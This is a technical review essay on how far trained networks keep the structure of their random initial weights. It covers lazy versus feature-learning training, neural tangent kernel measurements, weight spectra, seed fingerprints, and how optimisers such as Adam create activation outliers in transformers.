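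The preservation hypothesis does not predict such thresholds, because a network that was close to linear by default would not need more training examples of a relation to represent it linearly. However, the evidence is correlational, and common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways.

Controlled experiments with images address this weakness. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks from scratch to recognise two attributes, such as shape and colour, while withholding some combinations. They varied the number of values per attribute, the number of combinations in which each value appeared, and the number of images. Networks recognised new combinations better when trained on more values and combinations, but not when trained on more images of the same combinations. When the values and combinations had little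 diversity, the networks learned spurious features. With moderate diversity, the features distinguished the attributes but did not combine linearly. The representation of a combination became approximately the sum of a vector for each attribute only when diversity was high.

Such a sum makes generalisation easy. If a network has seen red squares, red circles and blue circles, the vector for a blue square is red square − red circle + blue circle. Uselis and colleagues proved that, with perfectly additive representations, two combinations per value are enough to recognise all the others. They selected the version of each network with the best accuracy on the withheld combinations, so the accuracies are biased upward. Still, the experiments show that whether the same architecture develops linear structure can depend on its data.

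### Where the scale of the initial weights matters

The initial weights can still affect how linear a network becomes during training. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved the case of a linear network with one hidden layer and two binary attributes, shape and colour. They measure the cosine similarity between the shape direction for red objects and the shape direction for blue ones. With a readout that is always optimal and data that treat the two values of each attribute symmetrically, it ends at

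(1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

Here νₓ and ν_y measure how strongly the inputs and targets depend on particular combinations of shape and colour, relative to their dependence on shape alone. The final similarity is 0.6 if both equal 0.25, and 1 if the targets do not depend on combinations. The formula does not depend on the initial weights, provided they are not zero.

The initial weights affect how the similarity changes during training. In data where shape dominates, a network that starts below its final similarity can overshoot it. Smaller initial weights give a higher peak, and with very small ones the similarity stays close to 1 for a long time before falling. With very large initial weights, which correspond to the lazy regime, the similarity never exceeds its final value. Small convolutional networks showed the same trend, with peak similarity falling as the initial weights grew.

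The networks that reorganise most have the best-aligned directions, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the preservation hypothesis. The formula is less reliable for ReLU networks, where Yang, Saxe and Latham found that the result depends more on the inputs and less on the targets.

### Many features in one space

Another argument is that linear encoding is useful whatever the data, because a unit in the next layer can extract a linearly encoded feature in a single step. Many features can also share the same space if few are active at once.

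Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, made this precise. Suppose the activation vector is the sum of zⱼaⱼ, where zⱼ is the strength of feature j and aⱼ is its direction. Reading feature i with a probe vector bᵢ gives

zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ), summed over j ≠ i

The first term is correct if bᵢ · aᵢ = 1, and the rest is interference from other features. If the directions are random in 4,096 dimensions, their typical overlap is 1/64, and ten other active features of strength 1 would cause a typical error of about 0.05.

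A network with m possible features needs at most on the order of k² log m dimensions to keep the error small for every input with at most k active features of bounded strength. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Garg and colleagues also proved an almost matching lower bound. Nonlinear decoding needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions, so linear decoding needs more dimensions when many features are active together.

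Random Gaussian directions are good enough for this construction, so initialisation could provide many nearly perpendicular directions, but training would still have to assign concepts to them. Unlike the preservation hypothesis, the interference argument predicts that linear encoding works best for features that are rarely active together, however far the weights have moved. The argument shows that such a code is possible and useful, but not that gradient descent will learn it.

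### Millidge's later alternative

In December 2023, Millidge proposed another explanation and called it highly speculative. On this account, SGD is a weak optimiser that makes good progress only where the loss is smooth and nearly convex (roughly bowl-shaped). A large network has so many parameter subspaces that the loss may be nearly convex in a few of them by chance. Training would succeed in those subspaces and make almost no progress in the others, whose contributions would resemble random noise and largely average out. Trained networks would then have linear representations because SGD cannot find any other kind.

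In this proposal, initialisation determines which subspaces are favourable, but the weights may move far within them. Some predictions therefore follow from this proposal but not from the preservation hypothesis. The main directions of the gradients and of the loss's curvature should stay roughly the same throughout training. Researchers should also be able to identify the useful subspaces early and remove the rest of the network with little loss of performance.

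The argument is weakest where it moves from convexity, which concerns how the loss depends on the weights, to concept directions, which concern how activations depend on the input. A linear readout from a random layer has a convex squared-error loss, but this convexity does not create a direction for a concept that the layer fails to encode. Millidge also acknowledged that the subspaces share weights, so training cannot treat them as independent, and that SGD probably can optimise some non-convex functions fairly well.

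## How far trained networks end up from their initialisation

Theory alone cannot settle whether trained networks stay close to their initialisation, so researchers have measured how far real networks move. Because small weight changes can produce large changes in the representations, several of these studies track the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which stays nearly constant in the lazy regime.

### When the kernel changes

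Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, followed the kernel of ResNet20, a small convolutional network with skip connections, as it learned to classify CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. They measured the distance between the kernel matrices K and K′ at two points in training as

1 − Tr(K K′) / (‖K‖ · ‖K′‖)

where ‖K‖ is the Frobenius norm. This is one minus the cosine similarity of the two matrices, so a kernel that only grows by a constant factor has not moved.

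The kernel changed rapidly in the first few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and then at a steady rate. To test whether these changes mattered, Fort and colleagues trained the network normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its linearisation around the weights it had reached, and trained that linear model. Linearising after three or four epochs beat linearising at initialisation by a factor of three. When the switch came between 15% and 45% of the way through training, the linear model did as well as the full network.

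They also copied partly trained networks and trained the copies on different random batches. When they made the copies in the first two or three epochs, the error rose along the straight line between the copies' final weights. Copies made later ended in the same low-error region. The rise between early copies is hard to reconcile with a network that stays linear in its parameters, because the usual losses are convex in the weights of such a network. The loss on a line between two solutions then cannot exceed the higher of their two losses.

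### Whether a fixed kernel can keep up with more data

A gap in accuracy at one data set size might close with more data. To test this, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared learning curves. They trained a convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer to tell dogs from horses in synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. They also trained its linearisation around the initial weights and the corresponding infinite-width kernel, with the same optimiser settings. The test error fell roughly as n^(−β), where n is the number of training images:

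| Model | β | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Linearised at initialisation | 0.185 | 42-fold |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26-fold |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10-fold |

The network's advantage therefore grows with the amount of data. It remained when the network was trained with full batches, without momentum, or without early stopping. With a learning rate ten times lower, the network's exponent was still 0.262. The experiment used the NTK scaling, under which all three models coincide at infinite width, so the setup favoured lazy training.

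The results for different widths are relevant to Millidge's premise that larger networks move less. Networks of width 16 and width 1,024 had almost the same exponent, 0.276 and 0.279. When Vyas and colleagues held the training set at 4,000 images and kept widening the network, its accuracy first improved and then declined towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The decline was clearer on a task with 1,000 images of house numbers, where they could reach width 4,096. Under this scaling, very wide networks do approach the lazy limit, but their accuracy falls as they do. The theory requires the width to be much larger than the number of examples, but in practice it is usually much smaller.

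A kernel taken from a trained network performs better than the initial kernel but worse than the network itself. Vyas and colleagues extracted the kernel after training a network on a fixed number of images, and found that its error fell more slowly with additional data than the network's. The kernel kept improving as the network was trained on more images, up to about a million, even when it was then used to fit only 500 examples. The reader's objection to Millidge's post was based on findings like these.

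Vyas and colleagues found that the kernel improved at a constant rate through most of training, whereas Fort and colleagues found that most of the improvement came early. They used different networks, tasks and scalings, so both findings may be correct. Under either pattern, the kernel at the end of training differs from the kernel at initialisation.

In *Understanding Sparse Feature Updates in Deep Networks using Iterative Linearisation*, Goldwaser and Ge (2022) tested how often the kernel needs to change. They trained a network's linearisation for K steps, put the resulting weights back into the full network, linearised again there, and repeated. With K = 1 this is ordinary gradient descent, and with infinite K the features never change. On CIFAR-10, updating the features only once every five million steps gave 81.4% test accuracy, compared with 82.3% for standard training. Between 8 and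 12 updates were enough to come this close. With no updates, accuracy improved more slowly as the training set grew.

A weaker form of linearity passes this test. Training can follow a short sequence of linear models, each accurate around a different point, and still produce a good network. But only the first point is the initialisation, and the later models use features learned during training.

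### Displacement in language models

Most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) compared GPT-style language models trained with six optimisers, including Adam and Muon. The models had 124 million, 0.7 billion and 4.5 billion parameters. The paper measured displacement from initialisation in the smallest, which has 12 layers of width 768. After 5,000 steps, or about 2.6 billion tokens, that model's weights and hidden states had moved substantially from their initial values under every optimiser.

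Zhang and colleagues plot the similarity to initialisation as curves, but the numbers in their comparison of optimisers let us calculate a minimum distance. All the models started from identical weights. For each checkpoint of the Adam run, the researchers found the point at which each other optimiser had reached the same validation loss, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights. The similarities ranged from 0.40 to 0.77 at Adam's 1,000th step and from 0.13 to 0.53 at its 4,000th. At the later step, the similarity between the Adam and Muon weights was 0.377, an angle of 68 degrees.

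If two weight vectors start out identical and end up 68 degrees apart, at least one of them has turned by 34 degrees or more. Turning that far requires a movement of at least 56% of the vector's initial length, whereas lazy training requires the movement to be a small fraction of that length. If both vectors turned equally far in unrelated directions, each turned by about 52 degrees. If their directions of movement were partly aligned, each turned further.

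Zhang and colleagues switched weight decay off in the main runs, so this movement comes from the gradients and not from a steady shrinking of the initial weights. But a measurement at one width cannot show how quickly displacement falls as models grow, and that rate separates lazy training from feature learning. For the two larger models, they used only Adam and Muon and compared losses, not distances from initialisation.

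Another limitation of the hidden-state result is that low cosine similarity shows that the hidden states moved appreciably, but not that their geometry changed. If training rotated all of a layer's activation vectors together, their similarity to the initial vectors would fall, but the inner products between different inputs' vectors, and therefore the conjugate kernel, would stay the same. The kernel measurements in image classifiers avoid this problem.

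Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that, although these models ended up in different places, after about 2,000 steps the losses of any two differed by nearly the same amount on every batch of validation text. At step 10,000, for example, Muon's loss was about 0.07 below Adam's on almost every batch. The pattern also held between models that started from different random weights, but not when one model trained on web text and the other on scientific papers or computer code. Which text a model predicts poorly therefore seems to depend mainly on its training data, as the data-based explanation of linear structure would suggest. However, the study measured only losses and similarities, and did not test for linear concept directions.

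### How much the initial scale matters

A trained network can end up far from its initialisation and still depend on it. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* They multiplied the random initial weights of ResNets by factors from 0.1 to 2.5 and trained each network on CIFAR-10 in the same way. They define initialisation memory as the gap between the best and worst average test accuracy across these scales. The main experiments used a nine-layer ResNet, 25 scales, ten runs per setting and a low learning rate of 0.001 that decayed over 300 epochs.

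With plain SGD and batches of 128 images, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a spread of 26.5 points before rounding. Networks at every scale reached more than 99.5% accuracy on the training images. Extending training to 5,000 epochs barely changed the spread. Under the same conditions, the spread was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW (Adam with a separate weight-decay step) and 4.0 for Muon.

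SGD can also lose its dependence on the initial scale under the settings that engineers choose for accuracy. With a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and randomly altered training images, the spread fell to 0.0 points and accuracy reached 94.2%, the highest in the study.

Part of the effect probably comes from batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's values to a standard mean and variance over the batch. Multiplying the weights that feed into such a layer by 10 leaves its output unchanged but divides the gradient by 10, so an SGD step becomes 100 times smaller relative to the weights. At the start of training, the relative step size therefore differs by a factor of about 625 between the smallest and largest weight scales in the experiment. Adam's steps depend much less on the size of the gradient, which reduces the factor to about 25. If this explanation is right, the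 least accurate SGD networks are closest to the lazy regime, which agrees with Chizat and colleagues' finding that larger initial weights push a network towards the accuracy of its linearisation.

The weights showed the same contrast between optimisers. Under SGD with a low learning rate, networks that started with larger weights also finished with larger weights. Under Adam, AdamW and Muon, the final Frobenius norms moved towards a common range. The initial norms differed by a factor of 25, so networks that finished with similar norms cannot all have stayed near their starting points.

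### The proposed forgetting timescales

Why did 5,000 epochs of SGD make no difference? Das and colleagues explain this with a network that has two weights, f(x) = a·b·x. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product ab. A gradient step with learning rate η replaces a with a − ηgb and b with b − ηga, and multiplying out gives

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²g²) · old (a² − b²)

With infinitely small steps, the imbalance a² − b² never changes, so the final weights depend on the initial ones however long training lasts. With finite steps, each step shrinks the imbalance by a fraction proportional to η². If η = 0.001 and g stays at 1, the imbalance takes a million steps to fall to 37% of its initial value. In practice, g shrinks as the network fits the data, which slows the decay further. Random batches keep g fluctuating, with a variance inversely proportional to the batch size.

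This reasoning gives three cumulative quantities, each summed over the training steps:

- For minibatch SGD, the sum of η²/b.
- For weight decay of strength λ, the sum of λη, because each step shrinks every weight by the fraction λη.
- For adaptive optimisers such as Adam, the sum of η, because their rescaled steps change the imbalance in proportion to η instead of η².

The dependence on the initial scale should fade when the relevant sum reaches order 1. Ignoring the decay of the learning rate, the sums match the measured spreads fairly well:

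| SGD setting, 300 epochs unless stated | Relevant sum | Spread in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 128, η = 0.001 | 0.0007 (batch noise) | 26.5 points |
| The same for 5,000 epochs | 0.012 (batch noise) | about 26 points |
| Batch 16, η = 0.01 | 4.7 (batch noise) | 9.7 points |
| Batch 128, η = 0.01, λ = 0.001 | 0.94 (weight decay) | 17.4 points |
| Batch 128, η = 0.01, λ = 0.005 | 4.7 (weight decay) | below 1 point |

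A sum of 4.7 leaves a spread of almost ten points in one row and less than one in another, so the sums give orders of magnitude, and their exact values can't be compared between mechanisms. The account of adaptive optimisers is the weakest part. In the two-weight network, a simplified Adam that moves each weight by exactly η changes a² − b² quickly, but if both weights are positive and moving the same way, a − b stays fixed. An optimiser can therefore change a quantity that gradient descent would conserve without erasing all dependence on the starting point. Das and colleagues present the timescales as an organising principle derived from simple networks, not as a theorem about ResNets.

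The number of epochs is a poor guide to how strongly a trained network depends on its initial weights. A long run with tiny steps can retain a dependence that a much shorter run with large steps and weight decay can lose.

### A direction set by the random seed

Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) report in *Transformers Are Born Biased* that the random seed, which determines every initial weight, gives an untrained transformer a strong preference for some tokens over others. They fed random token sequences to untrained models and recorded which token each model ranked first. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one token ranked first for 10.2% of sequences. Changing the seed changed which token this was.

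This happens because representations of unrelated inputs contract towards a shared direction. ReLU units have positive average outputs, which the next random matrix maps to a fixed vector that shifts every representation. The seed determines this vector's direction. The expected cosine similarity between unrelated inputs is 1/π after one ReLU layer, as in the word2vec example, and about 0.49 after two. With tanh, whose outputs average to zero, the expected similarity stays at zero.

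Attention then strengthens the effect. In an untrained transformer, an attention layer roughly averages the vectors of all the tokens so far. Suppose T such vectors each have length 1 and an inner product of 1/π with one another and with the vectors of other sequences. Averaging leaves the shared part intact but divides the squared length of the individual parts by T, so the similarity between the averages of two sequences becomes

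(1/π) / (1/π + (1 − 1/π)/T) = T / (T + π − 1)

For 128 tokens this is 0.98. Skip connections weaken the contraction in a complete transformer. In an untrained 12-layer model, Li and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.46 between the final representations of different sequences. The similarity was 0.25 without attention layers and almost exactly zero with only attention layers.

Contraction gives the untrained transformer's activations a large component that is the same for every input. This does not make the activations non-Gaussian over inputs, because a Gaussian distribution can have any mean. The shared component is the part of the representation that depends most visibly on the seed, but it cannot serve as a concept direction because it does not vary with whether the concept is present.

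Li and colleagues also connect the untrained state with attention sinks, a pattern in many trained language models where some attention heads put a large share of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Before training, averaging shrinks the variance of an attention layer's output at position i to 1/i of its value at the first position, which makes the first token an outlier. When they rescaled the outputs to remove this difference and trained a small model from scratch, attention sinks almost disappeared and language-modelling performance stayed about the same. This is good evidence that an asymmetry in the architecture affects what training produces. But the rescaling remained in place throughout training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the initial state. The asymmetry is also present for every random seed, so it is not specific to one initialisation.

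### Matching trained models to their seeds

Some of the seed's influence remains detectable after training. Li and colleagues developed a test that runs two models on the same random inputs and finds the hidden dimensions with the highest average activations in each. For every dimension found in both models, it calculates the rank correlation between their activations across the inputs. It then checks whether these correlations are higher than those between two matrices of random numbers.

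They applied the test to 12-layer models trained on about 10 billion tokens. For four seeds, a t-test comparing each trained model with its own initial version gave p-values between 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.0006. Comparing trained models with the initial versions of other models gave p-values from 0.035 to 0.43, although all the models had seen the same data in the same order. The test also linked five fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to Llama-2, but Llama-2 was already trained, so those results concern descent from a parent model, not from a seed.

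Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, looked for traces of a model's initial weights in the text it writes. They trained three 1-billion-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the initial weights. A classifier identified which model had written a given text with 39.9% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and a simpler classifier that used only word frequencies reached 38.0%. In longer runs, accuracy declined between 10 billion and 1 trillion tokens, and Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the influence of the initial weights gradually fades.

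These results are compatible because the tests detect different things. Li and colleagues compare a trained model's hidden activations with those of its own untrained version, input by input. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error of an ordinary correlation is about 0.01, and combining many dimensions reveals even weaker relationships. A tiny p-value here means that some relationship almost certainly exists, but it can be weak, and the correlations were small enough to overlap with those between unrelated models. The inputs were also random, so there was little direct reason for training to change how the models respond to them.

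Suzuki and colleagues never compare a model with its initial state. Their classifier can tell three models apart whenever they differ consistently, even if nothing of the original weights is left, because different starting points can lead to different solutions. It can also fail while the hidden layers still carry a trace of those weights, since training pushes all three models towards the same distribution of text. The seed-matching results for models trained from scratch stop at about 10 billion tokens, where the text classifier's accuracy starts to decline, so nobody has shown that the trace in the hidden layers lasts for a trillion tokens.

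Weight decay is one reason to doubt that trained networks stay close to their initialisation. Suzuki and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens for 25,000 steps, with a peak learning rate of 0.0005 and weight decay of 0.1. If the decay acts directly on the weights, as in AdamW, and the learning rate averages half its peak, decay alone would shrink the initial weights to about 54% of their original size by the end of training. Over a trillion tokens, with the same settings but 250,000 steps, it would shrink them to about 0.2%.

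### A trace without the structure, and the structure without a trace

Suppose a unit's activation before training, z, is standard normal over the inputs. After training it is s + 0.05z, where s is +1 for the half of the inputs that contain some concept and −1 for the other half, independently of z. The correlation between the activations before and after training is about 0.05. With 10,000 inputs this is five standard errors above zero, so a statistical test would match the unit to its initial version with confidence. But the distribution over inputs has changed from a bell curve to two narrow peaks, and its kurtosis has fallen from 3 to 1.01. The unit now encodes the concept linearly through s, the term that training added, and what remains of the initial activation adds only a little noise.

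Weights can also be Gaussian without retaining any trace of their initial values. The hidden weights in Guth and colleagues' resampled networks are Gaussian by construction, but they are fresh draws, so a test for the original draw could find nothing. Testing whether Gaussian structure survives training therefore requires examining the distributions of trained weights and activations directly.

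## Whether trained weights and activations are still Gaussian

Trained weights are easy to inspect because many developers publish them. Researchers usually look at the spectrum of each weight matrix, which is the list of its singular values. These measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. The spectrum can reveal correlations between entries that a histogram of the entries would miss.

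### What a random matrix looks like

Suppose a matrix has n rows and m columns, with n at least as large as m, and its entries are independent with mean zero and variance σ². If n and m are large, the Marchenko–Pastur law describes how the singular values are distributed. They fill the range from

σ√n · (1 − √(m/n)) to σ√n · (1 + √(m/n))

and almost none fall outside it. For a matrix of standard normal numbers with 1,500 rows and 1,000 columns, the range is 7.1 to 70.4.

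A weight matrix can have the spectrum that random matrix theory predicts even if its entries are not Gaussian. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) drew their initial weights from a uniform distribution and still found the predicted spectrum. A match therefore suggests that the entries are independent, but gives little information about their distribution.

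A trained matrix can also have the singular values expected of a random one even though training has changed what it does. The square matrix with 4,096 rows from the earlier example has singular values between 0 and 2. If we add a rank-one matrix s·u vᵀ, where u and v are unrelated vectors of length 1, random matrix theory predicts a spike at s + 1/s when s is greater than 1, and no visible change otherwise. Adding the matrix with s = 2 therefore produces a spike at 2.5, but with s = 1 the spectrum looks unchanged, even though this update turned the output for the input v by about 45 degrees.

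### One network trained four ways

Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, trained the same two-layer network from the same initial weights with different optimisers and learning rates. The network had 1,500 hidden units and learned from 2,000 noisy examples, each with 1,000 Gaussian input coordinates. The target was mainly a nonlinear function of the input's projection onto one fixed direction. They also computed the predictions of the network's linearisation for comparison.

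| Training method | Learning rate | Test error | Spectrum after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 5 | 0.364 | unchanged |
| SGD | 0.1 | 0.369 | unchanged |
| SGD | 22 | 0.238 | bulk and one spike |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | heavy tail |
| Linearised network | n/a | 0.319 | n/a |

The two networks that kept their initial spectrum did slightly worse than the linearisation, and the two that lost it did much better.

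For the first case, Wang and colleagues proved an invariance theorem for full-batch gradient descent that trains only the first layer. They assumed Gaussian inputs, a smooth activation function, and numbers of examples, input dimensions and hidden units that grow in proportion. If the layer is wide enough relative to the input dimension and the learning rate is not too large, the training error falls to zero, and the bulk spectra of the weights, the conjugate kernel and the NTK converge to the same limits as at initialisation.

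The proof shows that, with input dimension d, training changes the weight matrix by at most order √d in Frobenius norm, while its initial norm is of order d. The matrix has d singular values, each typically of order √d. The squares of their shifts add up to at most order d, so on average each one shifts by at most order 1, which is negligible compared with √d. But the whole change could fall on a single singular value, which could then shift by as much as its own size. The theorem therefore implies that the bulk of the singular values barely changes, but it doesn't rule out a few large outliers, or spikes, as Wang and colleagues point out.

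This is one of the few theorems that support preservation through the end of training without requiring the width to far exceed the number of examples. However, it covers only the bulk of the spectrum, and in the experiments the improvement over the linearisation came with changes outside the bulk. When Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate of SGD above a threshold, a spike appeared, as in the one-step theory, and it aligned with the direction on which the target depends.

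Adam moved many singular values out of the bulk, giving the spectrum a heavy tail. In a variant where the target depended on five directions, the 100 leading directions of the Adam-trained weights aligned strongly with those five. But a heavy tail is not enough for good generalisation. Wang and colleagues also started a network from Cauchy-distributed weights, whose variance is infinite. Its spectrum started heavy-tailed and remained so after SGD training, but its test error was 1.475, worse than always guessing the average.

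The pattern was similar for a small convolutional network trained to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 images. Gradient descent left the NTK's spectrum unchanged and reached 79% test accuracy. SGD gave the spectrum a heavier tail and reached 84%, while Adam gave it a still heavier tail and reached 86.4%.

### The random bulk of image networks

In larger image networks, part of the spectrum also stays random. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) examined many published models. According to Thamm and colleagues' summary, it found a clear boundary between signal and noise in small or older networks, and a power-law tail in state-of-the-art ones.

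Thamm and colleagues studied the weight matrices of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and of the published image classifiers AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19. After training, the gaps between neighbouring singular values were still distributed as in a random matrix. The entries of most singular vectors were consistent with a Gaussian, and the clearest exceptions were the vectors with the largest singular values. The distributions of singular values had heavier tails than the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts, but statistical tests rejected a power law in six of the eight layers they examined in detail.

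They also trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 units in three regimes by changing the scale of its output. Test accuracy was 50.4% in the lazy regime, 55.2% with the usual scale and 52.7% in the rich regime. The gaps between singular values looked random in all three cases, so they cannot be used to determine whether a network has learned features. The overall spectrum was more informative because it barely changed in the lazy network and gained the most large values in the rich one.

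The lazy network had learned something even though its spectrum was unchanged. When Thamm and colleagues restored one layer's initial weights, accuracy fell from 50.4% to 42.3%. They could see the learned part only after subtracting the initial weights from the trained ones, which left a random bulk and a few informative directions.

Deleting singular values shows how much a network depends on them. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, removed the smallest 20% from the layers of a normally trained network and a lazy one. The normal network's accuracy hardly changed, but the lazy network's fell significantly. In a second test, they deleted singular values that made up 80% of the total in the first two layers of a fully trained network and of one where those layers had stayed frozen at their random initial values. Accuracy fell from 46% to random guessing in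 the network with frozen layers, but only from 53.5% to 50% in the fully trained one.

In these small image classifiers, deleting the random-looking part did not hurt the trained networks the way it hurt the lazy and frozen ones. This suggests that the trained networks did not depend on random structure left over from initialisation.

### Transformers

Transformers depart further from randomness, by an amount that varies by component. Each attention layer has query and key matrices, which determine how strongly tokens attend to one another; a value matrix, which determines what information they pass on; and an output matrix, which writes the result back. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks sit between the attention layers and process each token separately.

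Staats and colleagues compared the spectra of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with the Marchenko–Pastur law. The query matrices had many singular values above the predicted range, but the attention-output matrices stayed close to it in all three models. In Pythia, the leading directions of every matrix type began to align with the main directions of the activations within 1,000 training steps. The attention-output matrices later lost much of this alignment.

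They then deleted one tenth of the singular values at a time from all of Pythia's matrices of a given type. Removing the largest tenth always did serious damage. In the query, key and value matrices, the middle of the spectrum also mattered, but progressively less towards the lower end. In the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more harm than removing some of the middle ones. A transformer therefore stores some of its learned information in the bulk of the spectrum, as well as in a few spikes.

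Histograms of individual weights show similar results. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) tracked Pythia models with 19 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The query, key and value weights started Gaussian, then shifted after about 20,000 of 140,000 steps to a shape closer to a logistic distribution, which has a kurtosis of 4.2. The MLP weights shifted within the first few thousand steps. The attention-output weights stayed mostly Gaussian.

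The attention-output weights are thus the best candidates for preservation, but they also changed during training. Their distance from initialisation rose quickly and then slowly declined, as did their overall size. Staats and colleagues fitted the Marchenko–Pastur law to each matrix's final variance, so a matrix could match the law even after weight decay and training noise had replaced most of its original entries.

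One observation in Conjecture's post favours Millidge's premise. The leading singular directions changed less between checkpoints in larger models. Conjecture suggests that larger models may stay closer to their initial weights or may form stable representations earlier.

Two studies from 2026 support the finding that most transformer matrices are no longer random after training. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* compared 168 matrices from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with Gaussian matrices of the same size and Frobenius norm. 98% of the trained matrices had more weight in the top of their spectrum. *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset* compared the same model's matrices with shuffled copies, which have the same entries in a random arrangement. About 95% of the original matrices had more weight in the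 ten largest values of their spectrum than their shuffled copies did. The heavy tails therefore come from how the weights are arranged as well as from a few large entries.

After enough training, some spectra no longer fit the heavy-tailed description either. In *Diffract* (2026), a study of language models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the attention spectra resembled the heavy-tailed form after 20 billion tokens but clearly deviated from it after 4 or 5 trillion. The MLP spectra kept a power-law tail.

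### How one coordinate can dominate the kurtosis

Transformer activations are far less Gaussian than the weights. The usual measure is kurtosis, calculated over the coordinates of the residual stream, the vector that each layer takes as input and adds its output to.

If an activation vector has 4,096 coordinates, all standard normal except one that equals 100, its mean square is (4,095 + 100²)/4,096, or about 3.44, and its mean fourth power is (3 · 4,095 + 100⁴)/4,096, or about 24,400. Its kurtosis is therefore 24,400/3.44², or about 2,060, compared with 3 for a Gaussian vector. The one outlier accounts for nearly all of this, and a histogram of the other 4,095 coordinates would still look like a bell curve.

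Real outliers can be larger. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) describes individual activations 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size in their layer, and tracks them through the training of Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found large differences between models, with maximum activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. In models with very large activations, one or two directions accounted for at least half of the variance in the middle layers, while in the others it took hundreds.

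In Conjecture's measurements, the residual stream changed from roughly Gaussian to sharply peaked with a long tail of outliers within the first few thousand training steps, and the largest values stabilised by about step 40,000.

The preservation hypothesis concerns variation over inputs, so high kurtosis across coordinates does not by itself refute it. For example, a coordinate that equals 100 plus standard normal noise is Gaussian over inputs. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that the largest activations are concentrated at a single token position and change little from one text to another. Whether such a coordinate looks Gaussian depends on which tokens the researcher counts. If it equals 1,000 at the first of 1,000 tokens and is standard normal at the rest, its kurtosis over tokens is about 1,000 with the first token included and 3 without it.

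### How the optimiser and normalisation create outliers

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* why large values line up with individual coordinates. The layers of a transformer read the residual stream through full matrices, so no coordinate should be special. If the network stored each feature along a random direction, every feature would be spread over all the coordinates, and the kurtosis would be close to 3.

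In a 200-million-parameter model, the kurtosis of the activations was far higher than the Gaussian value of 3. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280. A fixed random rotation of the same activations brought the kurtosis to almost exactly 3.

Elhage and colleagues first suspected normalisation, which rescales the vector before each layer and usually multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. But the outliers remained when all coordinates shared one factor. They then trained a model with a fixed rotation between the residual stream and the layers' computations. It performed as well as the original, but the outliers now appeared only in the coordinates that the layers used. They provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions.

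Later experiments support this. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) trained GPT-2-style models with several optimisers and measured a kurtosis of about 3 with SGD, 140 with Adam, and 70 with RMSProp, which also rescales each weight's update. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports the same contrast between Adam and SGD in a 12-million-parameter model. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that kurtosis grows more slowly with lower learning rates and with SOAP, an optimiser that applies Adam's rescaling in rotated coordinates.

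Activations look Gaussian after training with SGD but not with Adam, and symmetry alone predicts the SGD result. If we rotate the initial weights that read from and write to the residual stream, SGD produces the same trained network, rotated in the same way. Gaussian initialisation makes all rotations equally likely, so over random seeds the activation vector for a given input is equally likely to point in any direction. Its coordinates therefore look like Gaussian draws whatever the network has learned. A kurtosis of 3 shows that training kept the symmetry of the initial weights, but the representations could still be completely new.

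Muon has the same symmetry as SGD, but separate learned factors for each coordinate break it. This fits the results of Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, which combines Muon with normalisation that uses a single factor per layer. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way on 1 trillion tokens had no extreme outliers, whereas Muon alone was not enough to prevent them. The choice of optimiser matters less in fine-tuning. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found lower activation kurtosis with Muon than with Adam on four of eight benchmarks and no advantage on the other four.

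Architecture also affects kurtosis. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) changed the transformer block and kept kurtosis orders of magnitude below that of a Llama baseline over 420 billion tokens of training.

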